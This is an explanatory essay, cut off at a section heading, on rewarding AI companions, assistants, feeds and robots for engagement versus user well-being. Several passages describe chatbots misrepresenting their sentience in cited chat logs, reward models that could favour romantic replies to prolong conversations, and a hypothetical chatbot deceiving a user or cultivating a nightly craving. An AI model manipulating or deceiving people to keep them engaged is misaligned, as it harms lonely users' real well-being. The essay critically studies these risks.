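# Engagement and well-being as rewards for AI systems that interact with people

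## Systems that learn from how people respond to them

Many AI systems that people talk to or scroll through learn from how people respond to them. Developers can use the same method to improve companion chatbots, general assistants, social media feeds and social robots. They record what users do after each message, post or gesture, turn the record into a number called the reward, and adjust the system to increase it. The reward can come from engagement, meaning observed use of the system (session length, replies, clicks, return visits), or from user feedback, meaning explicit judgements such as a thumbs-up or a survey answer.

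People use these systems for company, for advice, or to get through a bad evening. This can improve or harm their well-being, meaning how well their lives are going for them over a longer period than one interaction. Much of that is social well-being, the part that lies in a person's relationships. Logs don't record either, so a developer who increases the reward does not yet know whether users are better off.

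### How many people use AI for company or advice

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship in 2026 vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. The narrowest count is in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who used them to search for information. One in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported from Pew's data that about half of US adults don't use chatbots, so the 10% who use them for emotional support or advice are roughly a fifth of chatbot users.

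*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from May 2026 by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, produced a much larger number, classing 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users". Its definition is broad enough to include anyone who had used a language model to amuse themselves in the past six months, as two thirds of the group had. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of internet-using adults and close to Pew's figure for companionship. Within the group, 31% called their chatbot a friend, and 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after using AI. But 35% said the chatbot at times agreed with them too much, and 27% said it at times wanted to keep them talking.

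Young people report more of this use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people seek out AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Many also turn to feeds when they feel lonely, with six in ten saying they often or always scroll through online content.

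### A companion chatbot as a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, contrast it with supervised learning, where the correct outputs are available from the start. A reinforcement learning system instead acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that brought higher rewards.

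Take a companion chatbot that talks every evening with a lonely user. On each evening it can comfort the user, or it can encourage the user to contact other people, for instance by ringing a sister or going back to a choir. Afterwards it receives a number. The standard description of such a problem, the Markov decision process, has these parts:

- The state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: how lonely the user is, whom the user could call, what the two of them talked about yesterday.
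- The action is what the system does, here comforting or encouraging contact.
- The policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can involve chance, such as comforting on nine bad evenings out of ten.
- The reward is the number that follows.
- The transition probabilities describe how the state changes after each action. An evening of comfort may leave the user calmer and just as alone. A push towards the choir may fall flat tonight and lead to company next month.

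"Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the present state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state.

The system maximises the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is tonight's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that γ sets an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With one step per evening, the horizon is about ten days for γ = 0.9 and about a hundred days for γ = 0.99.

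The choice of the discount factor γ can reverse what the system does. Suppose that encouraging the user to contact other people lowers tonight's reward by one unit, because the user finds it less pleasant than being comforted, but adds three units in thirty days. At γ = 0.9, those three units are worth 0.13 today, so the system comforts the user. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 2.2, so it encourages contact. A higher γ has this effect only if the reward includes the later benefit. If the reward is minutes of conversation, a higher γ gives more weight to future minutes of conversation, and a user who has found friends may talk to the system less.

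Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply to a lonely person, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the reward a response would receive. They train it on something they can record, such as a rater's choice or a user's reaction. Nearly every reward in this field is a proxy reward, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about.

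### What the system cannot see

The example so far has put loneliness in the state, as if the chatbot could read it off. In fact the chatbot has messages, times of day and usage logs. Loneliness is a latent variable: nobody observes it, and anyone who wants to know it must infer it from its effects. A decision problem of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process. The system receives an observation o in place of the state s, and acts on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given everything observed and done so far:

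b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Suppose the chatbot starts with a probability of one half that a new user is lonely, and that lonely users send long messages late at night on 60% of evenings and other users on 30%. One such evening raises the probability to two thirds. A second raises it to 80%, if the user's condition has not changed and the evenings are otherwise independent. This probability is the system's belief about the user, and the system can choose its actions based on it. *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard method of treating the belief itself as the state, which turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. Practical systems seldom compute beliefs explicitly. Instead, they feed recent observations into a network with some form of memory. A language model that takes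 the whole conversation so far as input has similar information.

These methods help a system choose an action, but they don't solve the harder problem of obtaining a reward that depends on the user's true state. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the system in the textbook problem as an ordinary decision process, so the reward can depend on the true state even though the learner cannot see it. A textbook chatbot would not observe the user's loneliness but would still receive a higher reward when that loneliness eased. Real companion chatbots have no such source of reward, and their developers compute it from the same messages and logs that the system already sees. A chatbot rewarded for minutes of conversation could therefore infer loneliness perfectly and use the inference to pick out the evenings when the user will talk longest.

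### Full reinforcement learning, preference training and selection

Developers use rewards in several ways, which differ in how much of the future they take into account. Full reinforcement learning optimises reward over the whole sequence of interactions. For the companion chatbot, it would compare policies by the rewards that follow over weeks of evening conversations, including the effect of one evening's reply on the user's state when they return the next day.

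Developers taught most chatbots how to behave in conversation through preference training, which researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give the chosen response the higher score, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the true reward function is unknown in this setting and must be estimated from people's feedback.

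RLHF in its common form does not account for what happens after a response. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), it sets the discount factor to 1, which would give later rewards full weight, but treats one complete response as the only action. This makes it a contextual bandit, a single-step problem in which the model receives a prompt, gives a response and gets a score. Many methods also treat prompts as independent of one another, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). When a lonely user returns the next evening, training therefore doesn't connect the new prompt to what the chatbot said the night before. A reply suggesting that the user call their sister is scored only on how it reads at the time.

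Selection requires the least intervention and can leave the chatbot itself unchanged. In best-of-N, the system generates N candidate responses and sends the one the reward model scores highest. In rejection sampling, developers generate candidates the same way but keep the highest-scoring ones as examples for further training. Selection can push behaviour towards the proxy just as training does, and like RLHF it usually scores one response at a time.

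### Four kinds of system

Companion chatbots are systems that people use for company, often presented as characters with names and personalities. Their developers publish little about training, and the fullest account comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the models behind the AI characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, and a preference model trained on those rankings supplied the main reward. Other models, trained on logs of real use, predicted how users would react. Two of these predictions, whether the user would continue within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, helped to select replies for rejection sampling. A later stage of reinforcement learning optimised only the final reply, with the earlier conversation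 held fixed.

So even for a product whose stated goal is engagement, Meta did not use full reinforcement learning over the course of a relationship. It considered longer-term effects through testing, comparing each new version with the previous one on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged with them. Nie and colleagues present the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being. They set out to assess safety, engagement and how faithfully a character keeps to its description.

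General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and do work, and their developers rely heavily on preference training. They also account for much of the personal use of AI. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 83% of AI companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and 8% had used Character.AI, a dedicated companion service. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference training suits tasks where a rater can judge success at once, such as writing working code, but is poorly suited to conversations about relationships and hard decisions. The outcomes that matter in those conversations come later and are hard to observe at scale, so developers use plentiful signals instead, including engagement. This is a position paper, and it infers the pull towards engagement partly from business incentives such as targets for retention,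 the share of users still using a system after a given time. Meta's account of its companion models is more direct evidence, because its developers name engagement as the goal.

Social feeds choose among posts that other people have written. According to xAI's *x algorithm*, the published documentation for the For You feed on X, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, and a transformer model predicts the probability that the user will engage with each post in various ways. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. The prediction step is ordinary supervised learning, and the weights reflect what the company wants more of. Such scores favour immediate responses, though some research targets longer-term behaviour. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), from Pinterest, observes that many existing methods put clicks and saves ahead of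 retention, and ranks posts partly by the chance that the user will save them and come back to them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses signals from users' subsequent behaviour as a surrogate, meaning an earlier, measurable outcome that stands in for a long-term one. In both cases, the long-term goal is still use of the platform.

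Social robots, which have bodies, come closest to the textbook picture of reinforcement learning. Akalin and Loutfi reviewed studies in which physical robots learned from real people. Some robots were rewarded for their own or the person's task performance, and others for keeping an internal variable in balance. In most studies, people shaped the learning directly, through deliberate praise and correction or through unintentional signals. Some researchers built the reward from engagement, comfort or attention. A robot can learn a separate policy for each person it meets, which few large chatbots attempt. But learning from live interaction is slow and tires people out. Human teachers also give less feedback as the sessions go on, and they praise more than they punish, so the reward drifts for reasons unrelated to how well the robot behaves.

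Users can treat chatbots and robots, unlike feeds, as someone to talk to, which matters for loneliness. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) attribute this to social cues, such as greetings and jokes, and to the impression that the system is itself the source of what it communicates. Neither requires much intelligence. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary watched him build the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, but still asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. A feed mostly carries messages between people, whereas a companion chatbot can take up time a person might have spent with a friend, or give them the confidence to call one.

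### The question

Suppose the developer of the companion chatbot changes its policy and the reward rises because the user replies faster, stays longer and comes back on more evenings. The user may be less lonely and glad of the company, or may have stopped calling their sister. A fall in the reward is just as hard to interpret, since a user who writes less may have given up on the chatbot or may be at choir practice. Developers compute the reward from responses they can observe, but their aim is to improve the user's condition, which they cannot observe. When does a policy that raises the reward also improve that condition?

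## Engagement and how it is turned into reward

Which responses the developer counts partly determines whether a higher reward means the user is better off. Engagement is the observed use of a system, which developers measure from logs without asking the user. User feedback, retention and satisfaction each come from a different record, though people often treat them as the same thing.

| | What developers record | Period it covers | What it leaves out |
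|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Messages, clicks, minutes, visits | From one reply to many months | Why the user stayed, and whether they were glad they did |
| User feedback | Thumbs-up, star ratings, answers about one reply or post | The moment of judging | Users who don't answer, and anything that happens later |
| Retention | Whether a user is still active at a later date | Days to months | What happened during the visits, and why people left |
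| Satisfaction | Survey answers about the service as a whole | Usually a session, a day or a week | Effects users don't notice, and life outside the service |

Some signals fall between engagement and feedback. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of academics and staff from seven large platforms. It classes a "like" on a feed as engagement, partly because other people can see it. A thumbs-up in a private chat goes only to the developer, which makes it closer to feedback. Satisfaction is an attitude, so even a survey gives only indirect evidence of it.

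In robotics, where there are often no clicks to measure, engagement usually means how involved a person looks, based on their gaze, posture and facial expression. Outside observers typically make that judgement, according to *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction Via Multi-Instance Learning* (2025). Someone who keeps eye contact with a robot can therefore be rated as highly engaged while feeling uncomfortable or frustrated.

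The four measures can also move separately. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg saying that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Changes to a system also affect engagement far more than satisfaction. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. A major change to Facebook's ranking in 2018 raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. Most ranking changes affect satisfaction too little to detect, so a team that needs a result within two weeks will get it from engagement.

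### Chai Research's reward model

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company turned use of the app into a reward. Its language models are long out of date, but few companies have published such a procedure in full.

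The paper treats engagement as the goal itself, arguing that a social chatbot exists to be engaging and entertaining. It assumes that people who find the chatbot's replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. Chai took its labels from the conversations themselves rather than hiring people to rank replies, which would have been slow and expensive. Annotators may also struggle to judge how engaging a reply is to someone else.

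Suppose a conversation has T exchanges, each consisting of a user message and the chatbot's response. The label for response i is

y_i = 1 if T − i ≥ K, and y_i = 0 otherwise.

A response counts as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. With K = 2, a conversation of ten exchanges yields eight engaging responses followed by two unengaging ones. The labels don't depend on the content of the messages or why the user stopped, so a user who leaves for dinner produces the same labels as one who leaves out of boredom.

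Chai then trained a reward model, built on the small language model GPT-2, to estimate the probability that y_i = 1 from the response and the conversation before it. For each reply, the app generated four candidates and chose the one with the highest estimate, a method called best-of-N. Generating more candidates lengthened conversations further but required more computing power.

The dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot response, so a full conversation appeared once for every chatbot reply in it. Each entry recorded how many messages the user went on to send, whether they asked for a different reply (a "retry"), and any star rating they gave. The team tested each reward model by randomly assigning users to the chatbot with or without it and comparing conversation lengths over at least twelve hours. A model trained on 24 million entries raised the average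 length by about 50%, and the largest gain the paper reports is 70%.

For models that beat the previous best, Chai ran a longer test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and measured how many were still using the app after thirty days. One thirty-day experiment compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
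|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that produced the longest conversations had the smallest effect on retention. Each retention figure has an uncertainty of about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between this model and the other two is probably real, but those two are too close to tell apart. The retention figures are relative changes, so a 30% rise would take a retention rate of 10% to 13%. The paper's summary presents the 70% gain in conversation length as leading to the 30% gain in retention, but conversations in the group with that retention gain were only 17% longer.

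Chai measured outcomes by conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention. It did not measure well-being, loneliness or anything else about users' lives outside the app. The experiments show convincingly that the reward model made people use the chatbot more. Any conclusion about whether they benefited also requires an argument for inferring what is good for people from what they choose.

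### What a continuation label picks up

A user's decision to send another message depends on more than the quality of the last reply. Irvine and colleagues found that delaying each response by one second made conversations 3% shorter, and delaying it by two seconds made them 6% shorter. Those effects are harmless, but some others may not be. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed logs that include users who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to run longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience.

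This is a correlation, and people who are already attached to a chatbot may both flirt more and talk longer. But a reward model trained on whether users keep talking learns such correlations. If its training data had the same pattern, it would score romantic replies higher even if romance didn't cause users to keep talking, and best-of-N would then select those replies more often.

Nie and colleagues at Meta later ran into a related problem with the company's AI characters. Behavioural signals, such as whether a user soon continues, were noisy even after heavy filtering. The balance of positive and negative signals also varied between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role play and requests for images, so a model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply. Partly for this reason, Meta relied mainly on annotators' rankings, though these were noisy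 too. Its trained preference models matched a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, and just over 70% on pairs where three annotators agreed.

### Smiles and handshakes

A robot's reward can depend on a person's visible reactions. In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), researchers gave the humanoid robot Pepper a reward of 1 when someone shook its hand and −0.1 when it offered a hand and nobody took it. A touch sensor on the hand detected the handshakes. The reward covers a few seconds of interaction, and greeting someone successfully is almost the whole task.

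Successful handshakes are rare, which makes learning from them slow. In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) instead based a robot's reward on predicting three events: a handshake, eye contact and a smile. A second network used camera images and the robot's chosen action to predict which of the three would happen next. The robot received 1 if all three predictions were right, −0.1 if all were wrong and 0 otherwise. The researchers regard the events as signs of a good interaction, but the robot receives the same reward when the network correctly predicts that none will happen as when it correctly predicts that all three will.

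The method still worked about as well as rewarding handshakes directly. After training on almost 14,000 interactions in cafeterias and other public places, the robot got a handshake on 51% of its attempts, compared with 48% for the robot rewarded for handshakes and 17% for one acting at random. Three volunteers also judged its choices to be slightly more like what a person would do. These are sensible tests of a greeting, but they don't show whether it improved anyone's day.

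In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018), a joke-telling robot learned each listener's taste from laughs and smiles alone. A study of 24 people compared it with a version that did not learn. As Akalin and Loutfi observe, people produce such signals anyway, so they don't have to do anything extra to provide the reward. Akalin and Loutfi also describe a robot that taught language to young children. Its reward combined engagement, estimated from the child's face, with learning gains, scored by how complex a phrase was for that child's level. A robot can test language learning during the lesson, but a companion for a lonely person has no similar test to combine with engagement.

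### Pinterest's stand-in for retention

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* explains why rewarding a feed directly for return visits works badly in practice. The reward would be 1 if a user returns within some period after seeing a post and 0 otherwise, but the return comes late, the signal is sparse, and any single post deserves only a small part of the credit. Pinterest's engineers therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts whether people will come back.

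The engineers began with people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% then became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. The engineers trained a statistical model to identify them from what they did on the day between those two periods. Given one person who became a regular user and one who did not, the model would rank the first as more likely to become one 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Saving posts and following a chain of related ones predicted return. Clicks and light browsing across many topics also seemed to predict it, but the relationship reversed once the engineers adjusted for how many posts each person had seen.

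The main reward adds up what a user does in the rest of the session after opening a recommended post:

R = w(a₁) + γw(a₂) + γ²w(a₃) + …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the user's later actions, w gives positive weight to saves, downloads and screenshots, and γ is the discount factor. A separate penalty applies when someone opens a post and leaves almost immediately. The ranking system predicts these outcomes for each candidate post and combines these predictions with those of immediate engagement.

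Pinterest's first version of the penalty used the same one-second threshold for everyone. Overall results on the home feed improved, but retention among less active users worsened, so the engineers shortened the threshold for that group to half a second. In tests lasting about a month, the gains were small and consistent. The reward for deeper sessions, for example, raised "successful sessions" by 0.36% and weekly active users by 0.1%. A session counts as successful if it includes at least one action such as a save, a search or a click.

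### Why a longer horizon still measures use

Longer-term measures of engagement correct mistakes that short-term measures lead to. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some of the ranking terms meant to hold back clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month the affected users were viewing about 0.4% more, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose within three months. In both cases, a company looking only at the first few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even if it cared only about use.

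Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, make a similar argument about a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. They treated conversation as a Markov decision process and aimed to maximise the average number of turns per session, measured over one to six months. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong the current conversation, but few people want to talk again to a chatbot that keeps saying it. They argue that such replies should therefore lower the average over months.

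An average like this one doesn't reflect how often people return. Someone who has thirty conversations of five turns each scores lower than someone who has a single conversation of forty turns. Zhou and colleagues therefore also count active users, and *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) treats turns per session as a short-term signal and sessions per user as a long-term one. Meta's measure of engagement depth has a similar weakness. It averages only over people who used the product during the test week, so it can rise when people leave. If half the users spend ten minutes and half spend sixty, the average is thirty-five, but it rises to sixty if the first half leave. Nie and colleagues also report engagement breadth, the average share of days on which people used the product, which would fall in that case.

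Each of these refined measures is still calculated only from the usage log, so two people with identical logs always get the same score. Two users might each have talked to a companion chatbot for half an hour every evening for six months. One has regained enough confidence to go back to a choir and enjoys describing rehearsals, while the other has let every friendship lapse. Measuring over a year or giving less weight to tonight's minutes would not distinguish them as long as their logs stayed the same. A reward that predicts retention from earlier behaviour, as Pinterest's does, has the same limit, plus the error in its predictions.

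### The user who leaves quickly

Suppose a user asks the companion chatbot how to word a message to their sister after a quarrel. The chatbot suggests two good sentences, and the user sends them and closes the app. The conversation has one exchange, so under Chai's rule the response is labelled unengaging for every possible K. If the chatbot had asked about the quarrel instead of suggesting wording, the user might have sent several more messages, and the response might have received a better label.

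The definition correctly counts this as low engagement, but it is a mistake to treat low engagement as evidence of a bad reply. Chai's second label would avoid this error and count the response as good, because the user didn't ask for a retry. A star rating might also have been high if the app had asked for one. Retention could be recorded as a success or a failure, depending on whether the user has a reason to open the app thirty days later.

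Zhou and colleagues saw this problem too. Skills that complete tasks efficiently shorten sessions, but they expected those skills to make up for this by leading people to trust XiaoIce and return. A skill that solves a problem quickly then gets credit only if the user comes back, so it gets none for solving the problem so well that the user doesn't need the chatbot again.

The same difficulty arises with a robot beside the floor map of a shopping mall. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) compared three rewards for such a robot, with 480 interactions each. One required a satisfaction rating of at least six out of seven, another required at least two exchanges, and the third depended on conversation closure. If a shopper asks for the shoe shop, gets clear directions and walks off, the interaction could succeed under the rating but would fail under the count of exchanges. But the researchers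 also note that people often use social robots as chat partners even when the robots are there as guides, and a single exchange may well disappoint those people.

### The case for engagement

Engagement data is plentiful and easy to collect. Every conversation on Chai's app produced labels without extra effort, whereas the app asked for star ratings on only 5% of responses. The ratings also carried little information, since 84% were the maximum four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies barely changed conversation length, but length is a poor measure for judging ratings and favours labels built from length.

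Engagement is also hard for individual users to fake. Someone might press thumbs-up out of politeness because it takes only a second, but hardly anyone would talk to a chatbot for an hour every night for that reason. But organised groups and unrepresentative users can still distort engagement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small fraction of users and posts often accounts for most engagement, and that engagement can be gamed. In 2019, Facebook found that people based mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular pages aimed at particular American identity groups, largely by copying posts that had already drawn high engagement.

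The strongest argument for rewarding engagement is that a system can't help people who don't use it. If a lonely person abandons a chatbot after two evenings, it can't later suggest that they join a choir. Falling retention can also be an early sign that replies are dull, slow or unpleasant. This argument supports making a system good enough that people return when they have a use for it. It doesn't justify favoring forty minutes a night over twenty, which a reward based on minutes always does.

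## Well-being as something the system cannot observe

Whether forty minutes a night with a companion chatbot is better for someone than twenty depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful for getting something else. Philosophers disagree about what that is. Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) sorts their answers into theories based on happiness, theories based on fulfilled desires, and theories that list things as good for people whether or not they want them.

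Suppose a user tells a chatbot that an old friend from the choir has dropped them. The chatbot asks how the quarrel began, rather than agreeing that the friend behaved badly, and the user describes mocking the friend's singing one evening in front of everyone. The user closes the app, ashamed, and sleeps badly. Ten days later the user apologises, and by the summer the two are having lunch every week. Was the conversation good for the user, and what should the chatbot have been rewarded for?

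### Pleasure, fulfilled desires and objective goods

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, one of the best-known modern hedonists, valued each experience by its intensity and duration. A hedonist would reward a companion system for the user's total mood over every waking hour, most of which the user spends away from the app. If the bad evening and the days of shame take away 40 units of pleasure and each lunch adds 5, the eighth lunch makes up for the loss. A reward based on mood at the end of the conversation would include only the loss, and the chatbot would learn to take the user's side.

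Parfit describes a version of hedonism in which one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. The user might likewise prefer facing what they did to being soothed. A mood rating would record that the evening felt bad, but not that the user preferred it to a pleasant one.

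The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could give someone any experiences they liked for life without their knowing that none of it was real. Most people do not want to plug in. A chatbot could do something similar on a small scale by falsely convincing a user that an estranged friend had forgiven them. If the user stayed as content as they would have been after a real reconciliation, a hedonist would have to call the two outcomes equally good for the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against dismissing hedonism on this basis alone. Caring about real friendships may itself be a habit that brings people more pleasure, which would explain their reluctance to plug in without showing that hedonism is false.

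Desire theories avoid the problem because they require the person to get what they want, not merely believe they have it. Economists adopted these theories partly because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas choices seemed to reveal what people want. But the result depends on which desires count. The user wanted sympathy that evening, so a theory that counts only present desires would favour a chatbot that gave it.

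Adding up fulfilled desires over a lifetime creates a different problem, which Parfit illustrates with an addictive drug. Someone who takes it wakes every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, which is always available. The drug gives no pleasure, but the sum rises because the person fulfils a very strong desire every day. A chatbot that created a nightly craving for conversation and then satisfied it would score well for the same reason. Parfit thought it more plausible to count only global desires, which concern a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Most people would prefer not to be addicted, even with a reliable supply. The user in the example may want, above all, to be a loyal friend, and the painful conversation helped with that. Other philosophers count what people would want if they were fully informed, which for this user would include knowing that the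 friend was hoping to hear from them.

A system built on global desires would be rewarded when the user's considered aims were met, and even the user may not know whether they were. Parfit imagines an exiled parent who never learns that their children's lives went badly, partly because of how the parent raised them. If the parent most wanted to be a good parent, their life went worse than they thought. Similarly, if the friend accepts the apology out of pity and only pretends to enjoy the lunches, the user's desire to be reconciled is unfulfilled, and a survey of the user would not detect this.

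Objective list theories count some things as good for people even if people neither enjoy nor want them. Friendship and knowledge are common examples. Parfit's examples of bad things include being deceived and manipulated. On this view, the chatbot would earn its reward for the repaired friendship and the user's more accurate understanding of the quarrel. Critics find such lists elitist. In response, hybrid theories count friendship as a benefit only if the person also enjoys or wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so a developer could believe that friendship is good for everyone and still think a chatbot should not push people into it.

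These theories often agree in practice. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) points out that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well on all of them. The user is also doing well on all three by the summer, if the reconciliation is real and the lunches are enjoyable. The theories differ over the evening itself, and over versions of the story in which the friend is pretending or the user feels nothing. Researchers measure momentary mood to test hedonist claims. The measure closest to global desires is life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of their life. The same things tend to be good for people on both measures, but a high income raises life satisfaction more than mood.

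### Loneliness, isolation and social well-being

Social well-being depends on more than how many people someone knows. The World Health Organization's summary *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) divides social connection into structure, function and quality. Structure is how many people someone knows and how often they are in touch. Function is the support they give and receive, and quality is how the relationships make them feel. Reconciling with a friend can improve all three. A companion chatbot can provide some of the function, such as someone to talk to at two in the morning, while the user sees no more people than before.

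WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) distinguishes loneliness from isolation. Loneliness is the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the connections a person wants and those they have, while isolation is an objective lack of social connections. WHO estimates that about one person in six is lonely and up to one in three older adults is isolated.

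A contented recluse who sees one neighbour a month is isolated but not lonely, because they have as much company as they want. Warren (2026) notes in *Toward a transdiagnostic modifier for clinically significant loneliness in psychiatry* that chosen solitude can support creativity and self-reflection. Hedonists and desire theorists have no reason to want the recluse to socialise more. An objective list theorist may think the recluse is missing something good, and WHO warns that isolation can damage health even in people who like being alone. A chatbot rewarded for increasing its users' social contacts would keep urging the recluse to socialise more than they want to.

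People can also be lonely among friends. A person quoted in *Experiences of Loneliness Across the Lifespan*, a review of interview studies, had many friends and described "how immensely lonely one can be in the midst of a friendship group". In *On Axiological Loneliness*, Alvarado imagines a committed pacifist whose country suffers a massacre and goes to war. Her friends and family used to share her views but now support retaliation. She has lost no contacts, and they may fully understand her, but nobody around her shares the value she cares about most. Spending more evenings with them might make her lonelier. Such cases are not anomalies, since research cited in *How do social networks, perception of social isolation, and loneliness affect depressive symptoms among Japanese adults?* found only weak to moderate correlations between isolation and loneliness.

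Loneliness also differs in how long it lasts. Most people feel lonely after a bereavement or a move, and Warren describes this passing loneliness as often useful, because it prompts people to seek company. Chronic loneliness can feed itself, because lonely people become quicker to see rejection, withdraw, and so have fewer chances to be proved wrong. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) argues that scrolling through a feed can soothe a lonely person at once without meeting their need to belong. If the person was about to ring a friend because they felt lonely, soothing them could even do harm. But for someone with chronic loneliness who has been too anxious to ring anybody for two years, an hour of calm may make the call possible.

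### What the scales ask

Researchers measure these things with questionnaires, which differ in what they ask and in the period they cover.

| Scale | What people answer | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | 20 items on how often they have feelings such as being left out or in tune with others | Usually not stated |
| Three-item version of the UCLA scale | How often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated | Usually not stated |
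| Lubben Social Network Scale, six-item version | How many relatives and friends they hear from, can confide in and could call on for help | At least monthly for contact; otherwise the present |
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | How much of the time they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life | The past two weeks |
| Momentary mood rating | How they feel right now, often on a slider | The moment of asking |

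The recluse would score low on the Lubben scale, which measures social networks, but might do well on all the others. The person in the crowd would score high on both the Lubben scale and loneliness. WHO-5 has no question about other people, so a person's score could fall because of loneliness, a bad back or a newborn baby.

For the user who quarrelled with their friend, the result depends heavily on when well-being is measured. A mood rating taken that night would show harm. WHO-5 a fortnight later would cover the days of shame as well as the apology. By the summer, the Lubben score might have risen by a point on each question where the friend now counts. Some answers might not have changed, because the higher ones cover ranges such as three or four people. On the three-item loneliness scale, moving from "often" to "some of the time" on one question changes the total by one point on a range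 from 3 to 9. Alma Economics's *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (2025), a report for the UK government, observes that such a shift can be a significant improvement in someone's life and still register as a single step.

### How far the scores can be trusted

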